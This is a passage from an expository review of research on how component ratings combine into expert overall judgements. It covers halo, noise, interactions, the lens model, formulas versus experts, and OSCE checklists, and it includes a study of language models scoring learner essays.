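Noisy components can also hide interactions. The standard check for an interaction is to add the product of two component ratings to the equation and measure how much the fit improves. *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules* (Busemeyer and Jones, 1983) showed that multiplying two noisy ratings compounds their errors. If two uncorrelated components each have a reliability of .8, only .8 × .8 = 64% of the true improvement appears in the results. With reliabilities of .5, only 25% does. The loss is somewhat smaller when the components are correlated, as they usually are, but a larger sample does not reduce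 it. A negligible product term is therefore weak evidence that judges combine the components additively.

### Component ratings that follow the overall impression

The halo effect makes the regression fit better because it draws the component ratings towards the overall impression. Edward Thorndike called it "a constant error" in the title of a 1920 paper.

A halo can hide a large residual. Suppose an expert's overall impression of a lecturer depends on six components and on charm, which is not on the rating form and is unrelated to the six. The average of the components explains two thirds of the variance in the expert's impressions, and charm explains the rest. If the expert scores each component on its own merits, a regression on those scores leaves a third of the variance unexplained. But suppose the expert moves each component score halfway towards the overall impression, as in Anderson's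 account of how judges rate a cruel person's calmness. The component scores then include half of charm's contribution to the impression, and the unexplained share falls to 7%, even though charm influences the expert's impressions as much as before.

Essays by learners of English show how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used an archive of 140 essays, each scored by the same 80 trained raters. The raters gave an overall score first, then scored ten components, including complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. They disagreed so much that Bannò and colleagues kept only the 12 who scored consistently on every scale, and calculated reference scores from their ratings, adjusting for each rater's severity.

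They then asked how well a single rater does, picking one of the 12 at random for each essay. If we want to know how complex an essay is, we would expect the rater's complexity score to be the best guide. The rater's overall score was slightly better. Bannò and colleagues also had three language models, since superseded by newer ones, score the same essays. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the reference score for the component named at the top:

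| Score | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater: component | .737 | .723 | .696 |
| One rater: overall | .763 | .762 | .750 |
| GPT-4.1: component | .848 | .810 | .340 |
| GPT-4.1: overall | .927 | .921 | .910 |
| Qwen 2.5: component | .753 | .769 | .457 |
| Qwen 2.5: overall | .738 | .764 | .754 |
| Llama 3.1: component | .814 | .824 | .554 |
| Llama 3.1: overall | .758 | .771 | .724 |

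Bannò and colleagues suggest that a halo effect may be partly responsible, alongside real correlations between the skills, but differences in reliability explain the single rater's results more simply. Raters agreed more about the overall score than about any component, and the reference overall score correlated almost perfectly with the reference scores for complexity (.993), logicality (.982) and willingness (.976). A single rater's overall score correlated .775 with the reference overall score. Multiplying .775 by these three figures gives .77, .76 and .76, very close to the .763, .762 and .750 in the table. A rater's overall score can therefore predict a reference component score better than the rater's own score for that component, because the overall score is more reliable and the reference scores are nearly interchangeable.

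The reference scores themselves need explaining, because willingness to communicate correlates .976 with the quality of the whole essay. The raters' overall impressions may have influenced their willingness scores, since all 12 gave an overall score first. Averaging their scores removes much of the effect of one rater's impression, but not the effect of an impression that all 12 share. Another possible explanation is that the skills really do develop together. A learner who can write complex sentences has usually studied English for longer, and so can also argue more clearly and say more. The archive includes four essays by native speakers as well, which widens the range of ability and so raises every correlation between skills.

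The language models scored each component in response to a separate prompt, so an overall score they had already given could not influence the component scores. Even so, GPT-4.1's overall score correlated far more strongly with the human willingness scores (.910) than its own willingness score did (.340). The human raters' willingness scores may have mostly reflected how good they thought the essay was, which would be a halo effect, or GPT-4.1 may have scored something other than what the raters meant by willingness. The correlations fit both explanations. For complexity and logicality, GPT-4.1's overall score also predicted the human scores better than its component scores did, but for the other two models the component scores were the better predictors.

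To get around the problem, Bannò and colleagues put all the components on a common scale, subtract each component score from the essay's own average, and look for components that are unusually weak or strong for that writer. This removes the essay's general quality and any halo that raises every component equally. They then test whether a single rater or a model can pick out the same weaknesses and strengths. On a measure from 0 to 100, where guessing scores about 12, GPT-4.1 averaged 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, and single raters averaged 31 and 35.

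These scores are a little high because Bannò and colleagues report the best result for each component. The single raters had a further advantage, since their own scores helped to form the reference. But GPT-4.1 did not contribute to the reference, and it still did far better than guessing. The component ratings therefore contain information about how one skill differs from another, which we could not infer from the correlations of .98 and .99 with the overall score.

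Another way to separate halo from a real link between skills is to have a different person rate each skill. Suppose one expert's scores for voice and clarity correlate .8, but one expert's voice scores and another's clarity scores correlate only .5. Disagreement between experts explains some of the drop. If two experts' scores for the same component correlate .7, correcting for attenuation gives a true correlation between voice and clarity of .5/.7 = .71. The correction is fair here because the two experts' errors are independent. Any further correlation between a single expert's voice and clarity scores comes from that expert's private impression.

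Different raters can still share a halo effect, for example if neat presentation impresses everyone. To detect this, an experimenter has to change one component and keep the others the same. If adding grammatical mistakes to an essay lowers its logic score even though the argument is unchanged, the logic score depends partly on grammar.

### Why a wrong equation can fit well

Even with perfectly reliable ratings and no halo, the fit of a weighted sum is a poor guide to how judges combine components. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, invented a set of errorless ratings to demonstrate this. A clinician judges how neurotic patients are from two test scores, one with eight levels and one with three. Half of the columns are enough to show the pattern:

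| | First score 1 | First score 4 | First score 6 | First score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second score 1** | 15 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| **Second score 2** | 20 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| **Second score 3** | 25 | 28 | 30 | 32 |

A higher second score raises the rating of patients with a low first score, makes no difference to patients with a 6, and lowers the rating of patients with an 8. No additive rule could produce this reversal, on any scale. The ratings follow a multiplicative rule exactly:

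rating = 30 + (first score − 6) × (4 − second score)

Yet a weighted sum of the two scores correlates .930 with the ratings, explaining 87% of their variance. A multiplicative equation in use at the time correlates only .899, because it sets the zero points of both scores at 0 instead of at 6 and 4. A researcher who compared the two correlations would conclude that the clinician adds the two scores.

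Birnbaum's second example produces the opposite mistake. The ratings are perfectly additive, but each one-point rise in the rating requires a cue to double, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The weighted sum correlates .933 with the ratings, and the multiplicative equation .998. The weighted sum does worse only because it uses the raw cue values, in which the step from 8 to 16 is eight times as large as the step from 1 to 2.

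Researchers had been settling real disputes by comparing correlations in this way. In one study of how attractive people found various jobs, the multiplicative equation had the higher correlation for 32 of 37 people. In another, 29 clinicians used personality tests to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, and the weighted sum had the higher correlation for all 29. Birnbaum's examples show that the results of such comparisons can depend on how the cues are spaced.

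Equal steps on a component's rating scale may not have equal effects on the overall rating. If an improvement in clarity from 4 to 5 impresses experts more than one from 1 to 2, a weighted sum of the component ratings will leave a residual even if experts simply add the components' effects. A product term added to the regression may then suggest an interaction that doesn't exist. Busemeyer and Jones point out that when two components are correlated, their product can pick up a nonlinear effect of one of them.

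Real data can mislead in the same way as Birnbaum's invented ratings. In *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, Anderson (1977) fitted an additive model to data from each of five earlier experiments whose results were not additive. The correlations between the model's predictions and the data ranged from .964, in an experiment where people judged the average loudness of a series of noises, to .9997, in one where six people chose a rod whose length seemed halfway between two others. In the rod experiment, the deviations from additivity made up only 0.07% of the systematic variance, but they were statistically reliable, and no rescaling could remove them. Anderson adds that he and James Shanteau found comparable correlations in data where the effect of one component changed direction depending on another.

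Any plausible model predicts low ratings for performances poor in every respect and high ratings for those good in every respect, and this alone guarantees a high correlation. Anderson objects that a correlation measures how far a model and the data agree, while a test of the model has to look at where they disagree.

Anderson sometimes kept a model despite a reliable deviation. In one of the five experiments, people judged how heavy cylinders of different sizes felt, and the deviation came from a single point near the end of the rating scale. Anderson attributed it to how people use the ends of scales and kept the additive model. How large a deviation must be to matter depends on the question. A correlation of .98 is enough for a university that only wants to reproduce its experts' ratings and doesn't need to explain how the experts form them.

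Interactions are even harder to detect in ordinary performances than in experimental ones, because good components tend to occur together. In the opening example, the judge rewarded the combination of good words and good delivery, yet a weighted sum explained 89% of the variance in the ratings when all four kinds of presentation were equally common. If 45% of presentations were good in both respects and 45% were poor in both, a weighted sum would explain 98% of the variance in the same judge's ratings. It would fit worst when words and delivery differed in quality, but only 10% of presentations would be of that kind.

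### Doctors and stockbrokers

Experts generally insist that they do more than add up the evidence, and researchers in the 1960s devised a fairer test of this claim. In 1968, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer studied how radiologists judge from the signs on an X-ray whether a stomach ulcer is malignant. They used analysis of variance, which separates the effect of each sign from the effects of combinations of signs. According to Slovic, the radiologists used combinations in many instances, but a weighted sum of the signs could predict most of the variation in their diagnoses.

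Slovic applied the method to two young stockbrokers. Broker A picked the 11 facts he considered the minimum needed to recommend a share, including its dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. Slovic gave each fact two levels, such as high or low, which makes 2,048 possible companies. Slovic chose 128 that would still reveal the effects of single facts and of pairs of facts. Each broker spent about ten hours rating these companies from 1 (a strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (a strong recommendation to buy).

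For Broker A, single facts accounted for 72% of the variance and combinations for 7%. For Broker B, the figures were 80% and 5%. Slovic writes that the radiologists' percentages were comparable, and that both sets of figures could suggest that combinations hardly matter.

Slovic disagreed with that reading because percentages of variance depend on squared effects. If a combination moves a rating half as far as a single fact does, it contributes only a quarter as much variance. So he also compared how far each fact or combination moved the average rating. By this measure, combinations made up 27% of the total effects on Broker A's ratings and 19% of those on Broker B's. He also considered a third rule, which counts all of a fact's variance as evidence of combination if the fact interacts with another. Under this rule, the shares rise to 36% and 85%.

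The third rule goes too far, because it would count a fact with a large fixed effect and a tiny interaction entirely as part of a combination. But Broker B's ratings give 5%, 19% or 85% depending on the rule, so a statement that interactions explain only a few per cent of the variance means little without the effects themselves.

Broker A preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. He explained that a high yield makes up for a poor outlook, but that a company with good prospects should be investing its money in growth. A weighted sum cannot capture this preference, because it gives a high yield the same effect whether margins are rising or falling. Broker A gave his reasons after seeing the graphs, so they may be rationalisations. But two of the combinations affected both brokers' ratings in almost the same way, which is hard to attribute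 to noise, especially as their ratings of the 128 companies correlated only .32.

### Qualities missing from the list

The companies described to the brokers were imaginary, so Slovic knew every fact the brokers were given. They could still have used other information, because both said that the descriptions reminded them of real companies. The problem is much greater with recorded lectures, where an expert can see and hear many things that are not on the rating form. Even a reliable residual may therefore mean only that the form had too few components.

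An incomplete list of components also distorts the weights. Suppose that experts reward a good storyline, which the form omits, and that lecturers with good storylines tend to be clear. The weight on clarity then includes part of the storyline's effect, and only the part unrelated to every listed component ends up in the residual. The residual therefore understates how much the storyline matters, and training lecturers to be clearer would improve their overall ratings less than the weight on clarity suggests.

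Adding a component can shrink the residual, but this explains little if the new component is itself an overall judgement. If Suen and Hung's experts also had to score impact, for example, the fit would almost certainly improve, because a presentation's impact is nearly the same thing as its overall quality. A new component is useful only if raters can score it without first deciding how good the presentation is. They could do this for whether a lecture begins with a question and later answers it, but probably not for whether it is memorable.

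### A design that would separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish noise, halo, combination and omission if it controlled both what the experts see and which ratings they are asked to give. Suppose ten lecturers each deliver a weak, a middling and a strong script, and deliver each script in a flat, an ordinary and a lively manner, making 90 recordings. A lively delivery would then accompany a weak script as often as a strong one. Each lecturer's face, accent and lighting would stay the same across their nine recordings.

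One panel of experts gives only overall ratings. Other experts each score a single component, so no expert's overall impression can affect both kinds of rating. All the experts rate some of the recordings again a few weeks later. These repeat ratings show how inconsistent each expert is, and comparisons between experts show how much they disagree. With separate raters, the errors in the two kinds of rating should be unrelated, so the correction for attenuation should no longer overcorrect.

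Another panel fills in the whole form, with half giving the overall rating first and half giving it last. If, after correction for noise, the fit between component and overall ratings is better for this panel than for the separate panels, the difference measures halo. If the fit is better among those who gave the overall rating first than among those who gave it last, putting the overall rating at the top of the form makes the halo worse.

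To test how component ratings combine, the analyst can plot the overall ratings and check whether the lines are parallel, as in Anderson's test. If they are not, the analyst should check whether rescaling the ratings makes them parallel and whether Birnbaum's range model accounts for the pattern.

If one lecturer gets higher overall ratings than the components predict in all nine recordings, and this holds for two separate groups of experts, the cause is probably something about the lecturer that the form leaves out. The analyst can then look for a candidate, such as charm or accent, and have new raters score it.

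Raters can score delivery from the full recording or from a version with the words made unintelligible, depending on what the analyst wants the residual to contain. Scores from the full recording already include any effect of the words on what the delivery means, whereas scores from the unintelligible version would leave that effect in the residual. Using both sets of scores would show how much of the residual depends on context.

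The crossed design makes mismatched presentations far more common than they are in real lectures. An interaction that explains 10% of the variance among the 90 recordings might therefore explain only 2% among the lectures a university records. The experiment can establish that experts respond to a combination of cues, but estimating how often that response changes a rating requires ordinary lectures.

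## Whether the unexplained part of a judgement predicts outcomes

An experiment like this could show that experts respond reliably to something the component ratings leave out, but not that this response predicts any outcome, such as job performance. To test that, researchers need to measure how much of an expert's accuracy comes from the components and how much, if any, comes from the rest of the judgement.

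### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judging to looking through a lens. An interviewer cannot observe how well a candidate will do the job, so they look at cues related to job performance, such as test scores and answers to questions. The interviewer gives each cue some weight, and their accuracy depends partly on how closely these weights match the ones that would best predict performance.

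In 1964 Ledyard Tucker put this into the form that researchers still use, the lens model equation:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

An analyst finds the terms by fitting two weighted sums of the same cues, one to the outcomes and one to the judgements.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correlation between the judgements and the outcomes |
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them |
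| Rs | Correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum fitted to them |
| G | Correlation between the two weighted sums |
| C | Correlation between the residuals of the two weighted sums |

If the cues are component ratings, C measures whether the unexplained part of an overall rating is related to the unexplained part of job performance. It is positive when candidates whom an interviewer rates higher than their components predict also tend to do the job better than their components predict.

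Researchers usually call Rs the judge's consistency, which is a little misleading. The imaginary judge who gave a bonus for good words with good delivery could apply it the same way every time and still have an Rs of only .94, because no weighted sum reproduces the bonus.

Suppose an interviewer has a G of .9, an Rs of .8 and a C of .1, and the job has an Re of .7. Then:

accuracy = .9 × .7 × .8 + .1 × √(1 − .49) × √(1 − .64) = .504 + .043 = .55

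If we replace the interviewer with the weighted sum fitted to the interviewer's own judgements, Rs becomes 1, the second half of the equation becomes zero, and accuracy rises to .9 × .7 = .63. The formula predicts outcomes better than the interviewer does, even though it only imitates the interviewer and contains no information about how any candidate turned out. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and call the formula a model of the judge.

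The result is less strange if we split the interviewer's judgement into its two parts. When all quantities are standardised, the judgement is .8 times the weighted sum plus .6 times the residual. The weighted sum correlates .63 with performance, while the residual correlates only .1 × √(1 − .49) = .07. The interviewer therefore gives the residual three quarters as much weight as the weighted sum, although its correlation with performance is about a ninth as large.

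The interviewer would predict better than the model only if the second term of the equation were greater than .126, the difference between .63 and .504. That requires C to be above about .29.

A residual that falls short of that can still improve prediction. If C were .25, the interviewer's accuracy would be .61, below the model's .63, but combining the model and the residual with the best weights would give .65. An interviewer who is less accurate than their own model is giving the residual too much weight, but the residual may still contain information.

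A panel can also be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose C is .2, and half the variance in each interviewer's residual is noise that the others do not share. One interviewer alone has an accuracy of .59. If many interviewers use the same weights and share the rest of the residual, averaging their judgements removes the noise and raises accuracy to .65, which is higher than the model's accuracy.

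### How large C is in practice

Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), collected these terms from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 version, average accuracy was .55 for judges and .64 for models of the judges. C had a mean of .05 and a median of zero.

These figures may understate judges' ability. Many of the experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted those missing values as zero. They considered this reasonable because of how the researchers had generated their data. If an experimenter produces the outcomes by adding random error to a weighted sum of the cues, there is nothing beyond that sum for a judge to detect.

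C was larger in the kinds of task where there was more to find:

| Type of task | Average C | Model's accuracy minus judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | .03 | .11 |
| Expert judges | .17 | .01 |
| Researchers supplied the cue values | .03 | .10 |
| Judges had to find or infer the cue values | .13 | .05 |
| Laboratory | .04 | .10 |
| Field | .09 | .06 |

Given their average values for the other terms, the novices would have needed a C above about .39 to predict better than their models, but their C was .03. The experts needed about .23 and had .17, which explains why they nearly matched their models. This is good evidence that the experts' residual was informative, because with a C of zero and the same other values, their accuracy would have been about .42 instead of .49. However, only 27 of the tasks had expert judges, and the terms are averages across very different tasks.

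Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C can differ from zero because judges use the cues in a nonlinear way that suits the task, or because they use a cue that the researchers left out. Even a large C would therefore not show that the experts perceived an emergent quality. The difference in C between supplied cues and cues that judges found for themselves suggests that omitted cues explain much of it.

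Other reviews also report that C is small. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of .08 from earlier work and leaves C out of its analysis for that reason.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with linear models of their judgements in 35 studies. They excluded studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn. The models were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, by .07 on average. Their advantage was .12 over novices and .03 over experts, though the advantage over experts is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

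Not all the exceptions in their collection are evidence of expertise. When ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, they were more accurate than their models by .14 to .17. But five students doing the same task were more accurate than their models by .19, so seeing what the weighted sums missed did not require clinical experience. Weather forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall were as accurate as their models to two decimal places.

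### Experts against formulas

A model of the judge is a weak formula because it uses the judge's own weights, whether or not they are good. Mechanical combination includes any rule applied in the same way to every case, such as a plain sum of scores or a weighted sum fitted to past outcomes. In holistic combination, an expert instead forms an overall judgement from the same information.

Paul Meehl began the systematic comparison of expert judgement and mechanical combination in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, Meehl summarised 20 studies and concluded that models led to better decisions than people did. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions and found that mechanical combination was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better than experts in 33% to 47%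 of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

For hiring and university admissions, the main review is by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. It covers 25 samples from 17 studies. These are the average correlations between predictions and outcomes:

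| Outcome | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the mechanical predictions explain 19% of the variance and the holistic ones 8%. The experts who made the holistic predictions knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information about the applicants than the formula used. A weighted sum fitted to a sample also fits some of that sample's chance features, so Kuncel and colleagues adjusted the mechanical figures downwards. Under their strictest adjustment, the mechanical advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse for any.

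Kuncel and colleagues attribute the difference to how people combine information rather than how they collect it. Many of the formulas in their review used scores that experts had given, for instance in interviews and group exercises.

Hillel Einhorn (1972), whose study Kaufmann and Wittmann include in their collection, found the same with component and overall ratings from the same people. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored nine signs on each slide, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived. A model of the pathologists' judgements did no better, since it reproduced their weights. But a weighted sum of the nine scores, fitted to the patients' survival, did predict it, so the pathologists had recorded useful information that was missing from their overall ratings.

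### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a formula usually does not need carefully chosen weights. Dawes called a linear model proper if its weights are the best possible for predicting the outcome, and improper if its weights are chosen another way, such as by making them all equal. In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tried random weights, keeping them positive and applying the same ones to every case. On average, these formulas matched or outperformed human judges in five tasks.

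*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, a formula that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued. Happiness here is presumably the couples' own overall judgement, so the example shows that two equally weighted counts can nearly reproduce such a judgement. It does not show that the counts would predict a separate outcome, such as divorce.

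Equal weights work because different weighted sums of the same components tend to give similar results. Suppose the best prediction of job performance gives communication three times as much weight as leadership, and their ratings correlate .5. A plain sum of the ratings then correlates .96 with the best weighted sum. If the best sum correlates .50 with performance, the plain sum correlates .96 × .50 = .48. Halo effects make component ratings more alike, so the choice of weights matters even less when one expert gives all the ratings.

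Equal weights can lose more accuracy when components are negatively correlated. If communication and leadership correlated −.5, the plain sum would correlate only .76 with the best weighted sum and .38 with performance. Giving a component the wrong sign can reduce accuracy further. But weights fitted to a few dozen past employees will partly reflect chance, so they can predict new employees' performance less well than equal weights do.

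If a model of a judge predicts better than the judge, but random positive weights do about as well as the model, the model's success is no evidence that the judge weighted the components well. The judge may contribute mostly by knowing which components matter and by scoring them.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with random weights on data that fit the question of emergence unusually well. Psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, rating each on seven components, such as communication, judgement and motivation, and then giving an overall rating of how well the candidate suited the job. Supervisors later rated job performance. The table shows how well each way of combining the components predicted the supervisors' ratings:

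| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980s (195) | Company B, 1990s (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Plain sum of the seven components | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Random weights, same for every candidate (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Random weights, different for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Weights fitted to the supervisors' ratings | .25 | .40 | .30 |

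The figures in the last row are inflated because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested the weights on the same candidates. The plain sum, which didn't have this advantage, predicted much better than the overall rating at Company B and slightly better at Company A, where the difference could easily be chance. The random weights that stayed the same predicted better than the overall rating in 77% of 10,000 simulations at Company A and in all of them at Company B.

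Yu and Kuncel blame inconsistency. At Company B, the psychologists predicted about as well as random weights that changed from one candidate to the next. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the psychologists combined the components that haphazardly.

Inconsistency may not be the whole explanation. Suppose the overall rating correlated .8 with the plain sum in the 1980s sample from Company B. The sum correlated .33 with performance, so if the rest of the overall rating were noise, the overall rating should have correlated .8 × .33 = .26 with performance. It correlated .16, so the rest must have tended to be higher for candidates who did worse than their components predicted. With 195 candidates, this could partly be chance. The psychologists may also have given too much weight to the wrong components or been impressed by something that did not help on the job, such as charm. Either way,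 these overall ratings show no sign of an emergent quality that predicts performance.

### Broken legs and other reasons to trust an expert

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. If a formula gives a very high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but we know he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. A broken leg is decisive, but so rare that nobody would have included it among the cues.

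But experts also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have something in their past that should rule them out. An expert who spots all 20, but also wrongly finds a disqualifying fact in 5% of the other 980, will overrule the formula 69 times and be right only 20 times. Yu and Kuncel make the same argument without the numbers. They say that real warning signs are rare, which leaves many more opportunities for error than for insight, and that they tend to make compelling stories, which tempts people to overgeneralise.

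Whether the expert should still have a veto depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Karelaia and Hogarth note that the lens model equation implicitly treats an error in one direction as just as bad as an equal error in the other. For an airline hiring pilots, turning away 49 good applicants may be acceptable if it avoids hiring 20 dangerous ones. The airline could also ask its interviewers to record each warning sign, to find out which ones should be added to the formula.

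Researchers' choice of outcomes may also favour formulas. A grade point average is a weighted sum, so one brilliant thesis barely affects it. In Kuncel and colleagues' review, the advantage of formulas over holistic judgement was .10 for grade point average but .01 for other achievements, such as completing the degree or impressing the faculty. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula. These results fit the idea that experts do better when the outcome is less additive, but the review's figure for holistic judgement on other achievements comes from only 161 students.

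A subjective outcome can have the opposite bias. If the same people charm both interviewers and supervisors, the charm in an interviewer's overall rating will predict the supervisor's rating even if it doesn't improve the work. C would then be positive, although the residual reflects only a shared taste. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models had an advantage of .08 when the outcome was objective and .03 when it was another person's judgement. A shared taste would produce this difference, but only four of their tasks had a subjective outcome.

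A task favours experts most when the formula omits much of the relevant information. In the tasks with more than three cues that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, judges' average accuracy was .62 when they had to find or infer the cue values and .46 when researchers supplied them. The tasks also differed in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to what the judges noticed. Still, someone who watches a candidate handle an angry customer has more information than someone who reads a score for "interpersonal skills".

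An organisation can use both the component ratings and the expert's overall rating without leaving the final decision to the expert. Yu and Kuncel mention a method called mechanical synthesis, which enters the overall rating into the formula as one more component. The overall rating will get some weight if the residual predicts performance and close to none otherwise.

### Scoring the components first

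Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) observe that practitioners and policy makers rarely use mechanical combination, in which a formula decides, despite strong evidence that it matches or outperforms holistic combination. This may be partly because people like making overall judgements.

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, directly compared the two ways of rating. In two experiments, participants rated colleges described by four cues, both overall and on each cue separately, and chose between colleges in pairs. The researchers then combined each person's cue ratings, weighting the cues either equally or by how important the person had said they were.

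The combined cue ratings were more closely related to the four cues than the overall ratings were. This is a poor test of quality because it would penalise an overall rating for including a sensible interaction between cues. The pairwise choices are a better standard because they come from the participants' own preferences. The combined ratings matched these choices more closely than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Neither standard is an outcome, so the experiments show which method better reflects what people want but not which would find them a better college.

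A third experiment, with job applicants, tested whether people prefer overall ratings because they make it easier to include criteria that appeal to the judge but should not count. The results suggested that separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant cues. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before looking at a case, the decision makers agree on a short list of components. They then score each one separately, on its own evidence, while trying not to form an overall view. Once all the scores are in, they discuss them and make an overall judgement, which does not have to follow a formula. This protects the component scores from the halo effect of an early overall impression,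 but still lets the decision makers take account of a decisive fact that the components miss (a "broken leg").

The idea goes back to an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored each recruit on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier, and gave an overall score. Kahneman later recalled that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier, unstructured interviews had, and that the overall score did just as well as the sum.

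This equal accuracy may mean that the overall scores contained information that the sum of the six scores lacked. If the interviewers had simply added up the six scores in their heads, the two predictions would have been equally good for that reason alone. But if their overall scores differed from the sum, equal accuracy would mean that the differences contained some information about how the soldiers would turn out, because pure noise should have made the overall scores predict less well. In that case, an average of the sum and the overall score would have predicted better than either alone.

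## Global ratings and checklists in expert assessment

Kahneman could check the interviewers' scores against how the recruits later performed as soldiers, but a teacher grading an essay has no such outcome to check the grade against. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, writes that no independent method exists for validating such judgements. If expert judgement is itself the standard, an overall rating cannot be faulted for predicting a later outcome badly, so the case for overall ratings is strongest in this kind of assessment.

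Medical educators have collected much of the evidence, because their examiners often score the same performance in two ways. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates do a task at each of a series of timed stations, such as questioning an actor playing a patient. The examiner ticks off actions on a checklist and also gives a global rating of how well the candidate did.

### Surgeons and family doctors

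Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 trainee surgeons, one to six years into their training, at eight stations where they operated on models. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then a global rating scale, and the other filled in only the global scale. Comparing their global ratings shows whether completing a checklist first affects the rating.

The global ratings were more consistent across stations (.89 after a checklist and .85 without one) than the checklist scores (.79). Checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in trainees' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

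Examiners could have guessed from a trainee's assured manner that the trainee was senior, which could explain the link between their ratings and training. But Regehr and colleagues found very similar results when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operations' outcomes. This is better evidence that the surgeons noticed something the checklist missed, because an assured manner does not by itself improve the result of an operation.

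A year later, Brian Hodges and colleagues reported a study in which medical students, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and practising family doctors completed two psychiatry stations. The family doctors got the highest global scores but the lowest checklist scores. In *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, Wood and Pugh (2019) describe this as the most frequently cited study behind what they call a "doctrine" that checklists cannot detect growing expertise.

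The usual explanation is that candidates earn checklist points for thoroughness, while experts take shortcuts. A student who doesn't yet know which questions matter asks all of them. An experienced doctor recognises a pattern early, asks the few questions that would rule out the alternatives, and loses a point for each checklist question they skip.

Suppose a checklist has 20 items, of which 6 help to distinguish between the possible diagnoses and 14 are routine:

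| | Telling items done | Routine items done | Full checklist | Telling items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student** | 4 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 80% | 67% |
| **Experienced doctor** | 6 of 6 | 5 of 14 | 55% | 100% |

The doctor scores lower on the full checklist but higher on the short one. If examiners' global ratings mostly reflect the informative items, they will seem to contain something no checklist could capture, even though a better checklist would capture it.

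*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compared real checklists of these two types. Clinicians reviewed lists of about 20 items for each of six cases and picked out the items that distinguished between competing diagnoses. The researchers then rescored 155 medical students on those items alone. The shorter lists separated strong students from weak ones better, and their internal consistency rose from .80 to .92. A broader measure of reliability hardly changed, from .504 to .533, so six cases were still too few to measure a student precisely, even with better items.

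Checklists have improved since the 1990s, and the doctrine has not held up well. Wood and Pugh analysed three years of an examination for internal medicine residents, covering 27 stations with checklists that focused on the key features of each case. Checklist and rating-scale scores rose equally with training at 13 stations. Rating-scale scores rose without a rise in checklist scores at only one. However, the same examiner completed both forms, so the scores may have influenced each other.

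Some skipped steps are mistakes rather than shortcuts. If an experienced doctor forgets to ask about allergies, an examiner impressed by the quick diagnosis might overlook the omission.

### How global is a global rating?

In Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, the reviewers found 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, in which examiners used both kinds of form to assess simulated procedures such as surgery and resuscitation. These are the pooled results:

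| | Global rating scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | .78 | .81 |
| Consistency between items | .92 | .66 |
| Consistency between stations | .80 | .69 |

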